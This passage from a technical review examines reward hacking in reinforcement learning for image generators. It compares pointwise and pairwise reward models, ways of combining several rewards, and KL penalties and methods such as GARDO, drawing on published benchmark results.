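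Bai and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry reward with a margin rule. For each pair, the scorer writes eight separate evaluations of each image without seeing the other one. An evaluation of the preferred image receives a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the other image's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation of the other image receives 1 if its score falls below the preferred image's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. For image generation, they set the margin at 0.05 on normalised scores. If the other image averages 0.68, scores of 0.74 and 1.00 for the preferred image both receive a reward of 1. Once all sixteen evaluations receive the full reward, their advantages are zero and the reward stops pushing the scores further apart.

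They measured the effect of each stage on two collections of human choices, GenAI-T2I and MMRB2. Each cell gives the percentage of choices the scorer predicted correctly, first leaving out ties and then counting a tie as half right:

| Scorer, rating single images | GenAI-T2I | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 58.9 / 54.6 | 59.4 / 53.5 |
| After training on ratings | 70.1 / 67.7 | 65.8 / 62.8 |
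| After training on choices too | 71.2 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 63.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used ratings and checklists. The choices added one or two points, and about half as much on MMRB2 when ties count. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B also reached 66.1% and 64.5%, apparently by comparing the two images directly. This supports the claim that comparing is easier than rating, at least for a general model. After training, the same model was better at rating single images than it had been at comparing pairs.

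Bai and colleagues compare the margin rule with the Bradley–Terry reward only by their score distributions. They did not train a generator on the polarised scorer, so we can only infer that polarisation makes pictures worse. The inference is plausible because when scores crowd at the ends of the scale, two good pictures get nearly the same score.

Used as a reward, the finished scorer raised FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval and from 70.8 to 77.6 on the short prompts of TIIF. The GenEval gain is close to the 7.6 points that Pref-GRPO added to the same generator, though the training prompts and settings differed. Bai and colleagues achieved it using pointwise scores with per-group division, the combination that Wang and colleagues blame for reward hacking. However, both benchmarks test prompt-following, and the only evidence of how colour and style changed is a selection of sample pictures.

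### When differences teach a scorer more

The Thinking Reward Model improved slightly with pairs, but the Qwen developers got better results without them. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. They assume numerical ratings are available and ask whether a scorer should fit the ratings or the differences between them.

Suppose annotators rate portraits generously and landscapes strictly. The rating of picture $a$ for prompt $x$ is then

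$$r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x) + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ is the part the scorer can learn and $b$ is the annotators' generosity toward the prompt, which is the same for all its pictures. A pointwise loss fits $r$, including $b$. A pairwise loss fits the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, where $b$ cancels. If two portraits get 4 and 5 and two landscapes get 2 and 3, the difference is 1 in both cases.

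The researchers prove upper bounds on each method's error. When the scorer comes from a finite list of candidates, only the pointwise loss's bound includes a term caused by $b$ that more data does not remove. When the scorer is a weighted sum of fixed features, neither method is always better, because taking differences removes the bias from $b$ but can increase the variance of the estimate.

Variance becomes a problem when pictures for the same prompt rarely differ in the quality being scored. If only one picture in fifty shows the right number of apples, most pairs contain two wrong pictures, and comparing them gives the scorer no information about counting. A pointwise loss can still use the ratings of correct and incorrect pictures made for different prompts. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the pointwise loss did better when pairs with one correct and one incorrect picture were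 rare and $b$ was zero, but the pairwise loss became the better of the two as $b$ grew.

They also trained simple scorers on text answers from a language model, using ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated answers per prompt, scorers trained with the pairwise loss chose better answers for all three reward models. With 512, the pairwise loss reduced the gap in reward between the chosen answer and the best one by 10% to 24%. Image collections may offer far fewer comparisons per prompt. Pick-a-Pic has roughly a million pairs for about 59,000 prompts, or about 17 per prompt.

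These results do not settle the Qwen comparison, because that scorer learned from choices instead of numerical differences, and Lee and colleagues leave Bradley–Terry losses as an open question. The results do suggest collecting ratings but training the scorer on the differences between them, which neither Xu nor Bai tried. The labels would still record how much better one picture is than another, and the scorer would not have to learn $b$, which GRPO removes anyway when it subtracts the group's mean.

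### The cost of comparing

Developers who use pointwise scores also object to the amount of compute pairwise judges need. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a pointwise scorer and a pairwise judge for posters, both from Qwen3-VL-8B. They consider the pairwise judge easier to interpret and well suited to filtering data, but think it takes too much compute for reinforcement learning on many samples. They disagree with Xu and colleagues about labels. They think human ratings are expensive and reflect individual annotators' biases, so they trained their pointwise scorer on choices made by a panel of large AI models.

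The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, but Wang and colleagues found the delay moderate in practice. They timed the reward computation in each training step, with four graphics processors reserved for the reward model:

| Images per group | Pointwise calls | Pointwise time | Pairwise calls | Pairwise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 264 | 14 s |
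| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

Four extra seconds per step is a small delay for a group of eight images, the size Pref-GRPO uses. The objection is stronger for larger groups. With the 24 images that Bai and colleagues used, the same set-up would need 1,104 calls and take about 50 seconds at the same speed. Pointwise scoring can also be slow, since the Thinking Reward Model generates a full checklist for every image. Both Xu and Bai avoid much of this delay by scoring finished images while the generator makes more, and a pairwise judge could do the same once a group has at least two finished images.

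The call counts also show that Pref-GRPO compares each pair of pictures in only one order. With groups of eight, the 32 pointwise calls imply four groups per step, so the 112 pairwise calls amount to 28 per group, one for each pair. The paper describes a comparison for "each ordered pair", which would take 56 calls per group, but the count agrees with what Chang and colleagues found in the released code. Comparing each pair in both orders would take 224 calls per step, or about 12 seconds judging by the other timings.

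### Order bias in trained judges

Bai and colleagues cite unstable verdicts as another reason to avoid pairwise judges in training. They found that general models often changed their verdicts when the two pictures swapped places. The test pairs were probably edited images, because these models had the same average accuracies as in the paper's image-editing results. The evidence is therefore weaker for text-to-image models.

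Lai and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they included UnifiedReward-Think, the judge in Pref-GRPO. They measured each judge's accuracy separately for posters where the first picture was better and where the second was:

| Pairwise judge | First is better | Second is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94.7% | 33.3% | 64.0% |
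| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 85.4% |
| PosterReward-Pairwise | 82.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |

UnifiedReward-Think was biased towards the first picture, but much less than Gemini-2.5-Flash. PosterReward-Pairwise showed almost no such bias, because Lai and colleagues had randomly swapped the order of the pictures in its training data. Developers can therefore remove most order bias through training.

A preference for the first picture in a group is unlikely to cause reward hacking, because a picture's position has nothing to do with its colour or style. The preference wastes training but should mostly average out.

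The accuracy of the two PosterReward models is a stronger argument for pointwise scoring. On the same posters, the full pointwise scorer, which writes an analysis before it scores, agreed with human choices 86.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a simpler version without the analysis and 83.0% for the pairwise judge. On a harder set of posters, the figures were 86.0%, 85.0% and 83.8%, in the same order. The pointwise scorers had an extra stage of training on choices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing one picture or two, but it does show that a well-trained pointwise scorer can rank similar pictures at least as accurately as a pairwise judge built from the same model.

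## The case for combining several rewards

A scorer cannot discourage a fault it does not measure, however well it ranks pictures. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to shortcuts that raise the generator's reward but damage whatever the reward leaves out. When the reward was GenEval, which checks only the requested objects and their attributes, the generator simplified its compositions and dropped the backgrounds. Training on human-preference scores often produced images in the same few styles and colours. The obvious remedy is to add rewards for the neglected qualities, but developers then have to find rewards that detect the right faults and combine them so that a high score on one does not offset a low score on another.

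### Ways to combine scores

Suppose one scorer measures taste and another measures how natural the colours look, both from 0 to 1. The generator draws four pictures for a prompt, and the algorithm computes advantages in one of three ways:

| Picture | Taste | Natural colour | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from normalising each score, then averaging | Advantage from the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
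| Oversaturated | 0.95 | 0.30 | +0.97 | +0.18 | −1.15 |
| Balanced | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.65 | +0.32 | +1.61 |
| Dull | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 | +0.17 | −0.23 |
| Poor | 0.45 | 0.40 | −1.62 | −0.66 | −0.23 |

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum. With equal weights, the oversaturated picture totals 1.25 and the balanced one 1.20, so training reinforces the oversaturated picture most. Its natural colour score was lower, but its higher taste score outweighed the difference. Giving natural colour more than 1.17 times the weight of taste would put the balanced picture first, but another group of pictures might need a different weight.

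Xu and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before adding them:

$$\hat A^i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_0^i,c)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in the group. Liu and colleagues explain in *GDPO* why normalising the sum instead loses information. Take two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing, normalising the sum gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantage when it earns both.

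In the example, normalising each reward separately ranks the balanced picture first but still makes the oversaturated one more likely. If the four colour scores are nearly equal, it can also create an illusory advantage within the colour reward.

Using the lower score as the reward makes only the balanced picture more likely. A milder version subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score. With two scorers, subtracting half the gap between their scores gives exactly the lower score. Researchers tried related ideas in 2024 with confidence-aware ensembles, which discount a reward when confidence in it is low, but later work with GRPO has mostly used sums. Using the lower score requires scorers with comparable scales, and a scorer with large random errors will often supply the lowest score and so determine the reward.

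A developer can also make one reward conditional on another. If taste counted only for pictures with a colour score of at least 0.5, the four totals would be 0.30, 1.20, 1.10 and 0.40. Liu and colleagues found that a language model often maximised the easiest reward whatever the weights, and that such a condition worked better than a larger weight on the harder reward. The generator still has an incentive to do just enough to pass the threshold.

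Pareto methods compare pictures without weighting the rewards. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The balanced picture dominates the poor one, but no picture dominates the oversaturated one, because it has the highest taste score. The oversaturated picture is therefore on the Pareto frontier, the set of undominated pictures, and a method that trains the model toward the whole frontier will still train it partly toward oversaturation.

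### What a second scorer repairs

Wang and colleagues tested a sum of HPSv2 and CLIP scores on FLUX.1-dev, with the same prompts as in their other runs:

| Measure | Untrained | HPSv2 | HPSv2 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 | 61.81 |
| UniGenBench, requested style | 83.90 | 75.20 | 84.92 |
| T2I-CompBench, overall | 48.17 | 46.77 | 49.18 |
| T2I-CompBench, counting | 61.88 | 56.34 | 61.58 |
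| T2I-CompBench, 2D spatial relations | 28.01 | 22.06 | 26.90 |

Adding CLIP reversed most of the loss in prompt-following, although the result was barely better than the untrained generator. The sample pictures were still oversaturated, but less so. This fits the idea that an added reward mainly protects what it measures, in this case the match between picture and prompt. However, a similar combination did not prevent the drop on GenEval in Sun and colleagues' DanceGRPO run, so the repair is not reliable.

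Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector. Their results for Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version of the generator discussed earlier, are the best evidence that two rewards together can work better than either alone. On WISE, training on HPS alone lowered the realism score from 0.547 to 0.475, and training on the detector alone lowered it to 0.517. Training on both raised it to 0.570 and raised the overall score from 0.469 to 0.516. This may be because the shortcuts that increase the HPS reward do not increase the detector reward, and vice versa.

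The sample pictures were still oversaturated, and adding the two scorers together did not prevent broken structures, because neither reliably penalises errors such as a third arm. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* similarly concludes that combined rewards in general make hacking milder and delay it, but that shortcuts can still take over after long enough training. It therefore still recommends early stopping.

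### Shared errors

Adding scorers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of $K$ scorers has random errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two scorers have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If the scorers' errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging four scorers reduces the variance to a quarter. If $\rho = 0.6$, it reduces the variance only to 70%, and no number of scorers can bring it below 60%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the scorers share, such as overrating vivid colour. Taking the lowest score does not help either, because oversaturation raises every score.

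Scorers tend to share errors when they are trained on the same human choices or use the same encoder, since no scorer can detect a detail that its encoder discards. PickScore and the common aesthetic scorer are built on CLIP, like HPSv2, and both rated the oversaturated pictures from Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run above the original generator's pictures. Adding either scorer to the reward would probably not have prevented the oversaturation. ImageReward and UnifiedReward use other encoders but also rated the oversaturated pictures higher, so using a different encoder does not guarantee different errors.

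Scorers that share an encoder do not always agree. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports a run that maximised the plain CLIP score for 400 steps. That score rose by 7.3%, and ICT, another measure of how well picture and text match, rose by 6.2%. HPS fell by 2.8%, although it is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. The fine-tuning had evidently changed what it measured. Before combining two scorers, a developer can run this kind of test by training on one and checking whether the other falls when the pictures get worse.

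### A reward for artifacts

Hong and colleagues built a scorer, ArtifactReward, to detect artifacts, which all their other rewards had missed. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a yes-or-no question about artifacts. They left the model's weights unchanged and optimised only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled examples.

The first version of the question was whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. In each round of optimisation, the procedure collects examples that were labelled incorrectly using the current question, and a language model explains the errors and proposes new wordings. The procedure then scores each wording by the probability of the correct labels when that wording is used, and keeps the best few for the next round. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate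 artistic styles and surreal elements.

Of the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures, ArtifactReward got 161 right, tied on 2 and got 39 wrong, an accuracy of 0.80. The best existing scorer, ImageReward, reached 0.68. ArtifactReward's accuracy may be overstated, because Hong and colleagues do not describe a set of test pictures held out from the optimisation.

They then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards. WISE, which uses GPT-4o as its judge, showed large gains in realism:

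| Reward in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |
| HPS and detector | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.5765 | 0.5210 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 |

The aesthetic score fell in every case, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. That may be an improvement, if GPT-4o gives vivid pictures higher scores, as the other scorers do. On the 1B generator, T2I-R1, which combines four rewards for taste and prompt-matching, scored only 0.495 for realism, and adding ArtifactReward raised this to 0.558. Adding a reward for a missing quality thus did more than adding rewards for qualities already covered.

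ArtifactReward depends only on the image, not the prompt. A generator could get a high score by drawing fewer objects, since an empty beach has little in it that could be drawn wrong. It could also hide a badly drawn hand in loose brushwork, because the scoring question exempts artistic style. The other rewards have to offset what the generator gains from these shortcuts.

### Written rules

Kao and colleagues divide quality into many small rewards, each a written rule. Their method, AutoRubric-T2I, learns the rules from 256 human choices between pictures:

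1. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred the winning picture in each pair and turns its explanations into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B judges every picture against every rule, and its probability of "yes" becomes the score for that rule.
3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices. It penalises the total size of the weights, which drives those of redundant rules to zero, and the method keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights.
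4. Gemini examines 16 pairs that the current rules get wrong and proposes new ones. The cycle runs for up to ten rounds.

The reward is the weighted sum of the rule scores. Kao and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared it with the scorers whose preference data had supplied the 256 choices:

| Benchmark | Untrained | HPSv3 | Rules from HPSv3's data | PickScore | Rules from PickScore's data |
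|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF, short prompts | 65.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| – requested style | 87.6 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

The rules avoided the losses seen with HPSv3, even though both came from the same kind of human choices. Much of the gain may come from asking a strong vision-language model explicit questions. An older method, AutoRule, weighted its rules equally and used the same judge. With HPSv3's data, it scored 62.1 on UniGenBench++'s short prompts, only 0.6 below AutoRubric-T2I, and 69.1 on TIIF's short prompts.

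Human raters also preferred AutoRubric-T2I. Thirty people each chose the best of four pictures for 20 prompts, and they picked the AutoRubric-T2I picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The result could change considerably with different prompts, because the study used only 20.

Anyone can check written rules for loopholes. In one published set, learned from HPSv3's data, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, asks for realistic and sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere. Three rules against leaving out requested subjects or objects have weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. A picture that got full marks for lighting but failed all three would gain 0.90 more from the lighting rule than it lost on the others. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above correct text and object counts when the picture looks much better. The method apparently learned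 this preference from the human choices in the data. Developers can delete such a rule, which they cannot do with a preference encoded in HPSv3's model weights.

Applying the rules also takes a lot of computation. The vision-language model evaluates each picture up to 20 times, so a group of 24 pictures can require 480 evaluations, more than the 276 needed to compare every pair once.

### Rewards that change during training

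With a fixed set of rewards, the generator can eventually learn to produce flaws that none of them penalize. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead update the reward model as the generator changes. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore and a set of good reference pictures. PickScore stays unchanged as long as the references score higher on average than the generator's pictures. When the generator's pictures score higher, which the researchers take as a sign of hacking, Adv-GRPO retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher again.

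With Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator, Adv-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore as Flow-GRPO (22.78 versus 22.82), but human evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures for image quality in 70% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that two generators can receive nearly equal rewards for pictures of very different quality. Image quality was still worse than the original generator's, so some of PickScore's bias remained after the retraining.

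Mao and colleagues also tried an ordinary combination of PickScore and a check on rendered text. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained generator's 21.70. The easier reward seems to have dominated training, as Liu and colleagues observed with language models, although a different weighting might have prevented this.

A second version takes its reward from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions or human ratings. A small network on top of DINOv2 learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones, using both whole images and patches. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of images from the generator trained with this reward in 72.4% of comparisons with the original generator. They also favoured its images for quality and agreement with the prompt.

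This reward depends on reference images that another model, Qwen-Image, generated. Any distinctive trait of Qwen-Image's pictures helps the scorer to recognise a reference, so the generator being trained earns reward by copying it. When Mao and colleagues deliberately used anime pictures as references, Stable Diffusion 3 learned to produce anime. References in a narrow range of styles could therefore cause aesthetic collapse. The DINOv2 scorer also doesn't receive the prompt, so it cannot directly penalise prompt drift.

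### A separate target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* attributes hacking partly to weighted sums that push every picture toward the same high total. A prompt for a plain grey wall may not allow as high a score as one for a sunset, so pushing its pictures toward the same total encourages shortcuts. The method therefore generates 50 pictures for each prompt before training and finds their Pareto frontier. During training, it uses optimal transport to match the scores of new pictures to points on the frontier, keeping the total squared distance small. It then updates the generator through the scorers' gradients to reduce that distance, without using GRPO.

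The researchers started with four rewards and had GPT-4o inspect the pictures at intervals. When it detected early signs of collapse, the method removed the responsible reward and returned to an earlier version of the generator. This eliminated CLIP and HPS, which had predicted human choices correctly 60% and 73% of the time. It left ICT and HP (a human-preference scorer), which were each right about 88% of the time. In the final phase, the best new pictures could extend the frontier.

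The trained generator beat the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on all four rewards for 17.1% of pictures, compared with 13.4% for training on the best weighted sum of the four and 13.7% for training on HP alone. Human annotators preferred the method to the weighted sum in 80% of comparisons, but to HP alone in only 61%. Training on one good reward therefore worked better than training on a sum of two good and two poor ones, which is evidence against adding rewards indiscriminately.

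The initial frontier limits hacking because it contains only scores that the original generator could reach. That limit disappears once new pictures can extend the frontier. If ICT and HP both overrate some kind of picture, such pictures become the new targets, and the only remaining safeguard is GPT-4o's ability to detect the error.

### Different weights for different prompts

Xu and colleagues adapt the rewards' weights to the type of prompt, instead of adapting the targets. They trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL with three rewards, for alignment with the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. The alignment scorer checks objects and their number first, then attributes, spatial relations and actions. A picture that fails the most important checks can get only a low alignment score, however well it does on the rest. The portrait scorer judges facial attractiveness and the realism of skin and hair, and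 looks for errors such as a wrong number of fingers. Xu and colleagues give the portrait scorer more weight for portrait prompts and the alignment scorer more weight for typography prompts. They vary the weights to keep the generator from settling on one dominant style.

On Qwen-Image-Bench, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84. All five categories improved, including alignment (from 57.64 to 59.28) and real-world fidelity (from 47.54 to 51.83), so the benchmark shows no sign that the generator gained in one area by getting worse in another. Xu and colleagues did not compare the three rewards with a single one, and the final model also went through a further stage of training, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from combining the rewards.

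The cap on alignment scores applies only within the alignment reward. After normalisation, a high aesthetic or portrait score can still compensate for a missing object, as in any weighted sum. All three scorers are fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models, so they may also miss the same details. A generator that maximises attractiveness to raise its portrait score may give everyone a similar face, and none of the scorers would detect this because each rates one picture at a time.

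## The case for limiting how far the generator moves

Combining rewards protects only the qualities that some scorer measures, and developers cannot anticipate every fault. Another approach is to assume that the scorer will be wrong somewhere and limit how far the generator may move from its starting point.

The argument for limiting how far the generator moves is that a scorer learns from a finite set of images and becomes unreliable on images unlike them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leads to reward hacking. Early in training, high rewards correspond to real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the generator toward outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) expect even large scorers, such as those in *RewardDance*,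 to remain vulnerable to unfamiliar images.

This account fits oversaturation that worsens late in a run, but not every known failure. For example, HPSv3 scored a colour hallway higher than the black-and-white one the prompt asked for, though neither image was unusual. A generator can exploit that kind of error without moving far.

### What the penalty does

The usual restraint is the KL penalty in the GRPO objective. For one prompt, with $\pi(x)$ the probability that the trained generator makes image $x$, training with the penalty maximises

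$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)R(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}.$$

To find the best generator, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $R(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = p^*$. The best generator is therefore the original one with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

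Suppose 10% of the original generator's pictures are oversaturated and score 0.33, while the rest score 0.30. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.01$, the odds of an oversaturated picture rise by a factor of $e^{3}$, about 20, and the share of such pictures rises to about 69%. With $\beta = 0.03$, the factor is $e^{1}$, about 2.7, and the share rises only to 23%. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring generator makes only oversaturated pictures.

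The penalty limits real and false improvements alike. If the pictures scoring 0.33 were actually better, the same $\beta$ would limit the generator's movement toward them by the same amount.

### The penalty in a flow model

A flow model makes an image in many steps, and training penalises each one. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) writes the objective as the reward of the finished image minus $\beta$ times the sum of the step penalties. At each step, the trained and original generators draw from Gaussians with the same variance but different means. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. With Flow-GRPO's sampler, this becomes

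$$D_t = \frac{|\Delta t|}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^{2}\bigl\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\bigr\|^2,$$

a weighted squared difference between the two networks' predicted velocities. Since Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the weight is proportional to $|\Delta t|(1-t)/t$. For steps of equal length, the same change in velocity costs 81 times as much at $t=0.1$, where the sampler refines texture, as at $t=0.9$, where it sets the layout. (A flow model reaches $p^*$ only approximately, because training cannot change the starting noise.)

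The division by the group's standard deviation, which Sun and colleagues blame for reward hacking, also weakens the penalty. If $s$ is that deviation, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, and both count as constants, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-\mu}{s} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{s}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[R]-\mu-\beta s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigr).$$

The division thus replaces $\beta$ with $\beta s$. In the example above, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.009, so a nominal $\beta$ of 0.03 acts like 0.00027, and almost all of the best generator's pictures are saturated. Keeping their share at 23% would take a nominal $\beta$ of about 3.3. The restraint is weakest in groups whose scores differ least, which are also the groups where the scorer's errors matter most. (A batch-wide deviation would restrain all groups equally.)

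In practice $s$ changes as the pictures change, so the formula is only a guide. It shows that a published $\beta$ is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the code normalises rewards. It also suggests that, at the values researchers use, the penalty works mainly by slowing the generator's movement away from its starting point, since the point where reward and penalty finally balance would allow a great deal of hacking.

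### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. The rewards were GenEval's checks on objects and their arrangement, the accuracy of written text, and PickScore. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 for the first two and 0.01 for PickScore, and measured image quality on DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts:

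| Reward in training | Penalty | Reward reached | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
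| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The GenEval runs are strong evidence for limiting how far the generator moves. The generators trained with and without the penalty followed the test prompts equally well, but DeQA, the measure of image quality, fell by about a third without the penalty.

For PickScore, the quality measures barely differ with and without the penalty, perhaps because they reward the same qualities as PickScore. The penalty did prevent aesthetic collapse, but Liu and colleagues show this only in sample pictures. A later paper by He and colleagues measured variety on the same generator as the average distance between the features of images made for one prompt. Training on GenEval without the penalty lowered this distance from 21.84 to 15.60. It was 21.73 after a run with a penalty of $\beta = 0.01$,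 but that run also left out the division by the standard deviation.

A simpler way to limit movement is to stop training early. This needs no second model, but a developer has to notice the decline in time, and *GRPO-Guard* warns that training may end before the generator has learned the task. Early stopping also can't replace the penalty, because the penalty does more than slow training. In the learning curves of Liu and colleagues, the generator trained with the penalty eventually reached the same high reward as without it, and did so without losing image quality. Many different generators can reach a GenEval score of 0.95, and the penalty steers training towards those that resemble the original in everything the reward ignores. Nothing steers an unpenalised run towards such generators, and stopping it early only gives an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

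The penalty did not remove hacking altogether. Liu and colleagues report that it still occurred for certain prompts, and that training took longer.

### Slow learning and a weak reference

He and colleagues object that the penalty keeps the generator close to the original model, which it is supposed to improve on. If two pictures receive the same reward but the original model makes one of them a thousand times less often, the best generator under the penalty also makes it a thousand times less often. They also argue that the penalty grows as the generator improves, until it outweighs the reward.

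They tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects and then asking for ten or eleven. The table gives the share of correct counts after 2,000 steps:

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
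| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The penalty clearly reduced accuracy within the training budget, but slow learning probably explains more of this than the original model's weakness. Suppose the original model gets a prompt for nine objects right 28% of the time, and every wrong picture is off by one. Under Flow-GRPO's counting reward, that mistake lowers the reward by 0.11. With $\beta = 0.04$, the best generator under this penalty would draw nine objects about 86% of the time, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would raise this further. A run that reached only 41% was still far from that limit.

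*iADD* (2026) compared methods at equal reward and at equal diversity, so a penalised run could not look safer simply because it had learned less. Adding a KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but it still did worse than the paper's own method without the penalty.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, tries to keep the protection and avoid the delay. They reason that a picture needs the penalty only if its reward is wrong, and they use disagreement between scorers to find such pictures. The method changes training in three ways:

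1. **Selective penalty.** For each picture, the algorithm computes the share of other pictures in the batch that it outscores on the training reward. It subtracts the average of the same share under two other scorers, an aesthetic scorer and ImageReward. A picture that outscores 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% and 40% on the other two gets 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Only the highest values, about 10% of pictures, incur the penalty.
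2. **Moving reference.** The algorithm replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence exceeds 0.0001, or otherwise after 100 gradient steps.
3. **Reward for variety.** The algorithm multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between the picture and its nearest neighbour in the group. Since this distance is usually below 1, the formula as printed shrinks all positive advantages, and those of near-duplicates the most.

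The results of training on GenEval for 2,000 steps show what each part contributes:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by the deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the reward for variety | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
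| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Leaving out the division recovered only 6% of the loss in HPSv3, and 13% in a similar experiment on text accuracy. Adding the penalty recovered all of it. This suggests that normalisation is not the main cause of hacking, at least for rewards of this kind. GenEval's rewards come from fixed rules and often differ clearly within a group, so the experiment does not test what happens when HPSv2 or CLIP gives nearly equal scores to the images in a group.

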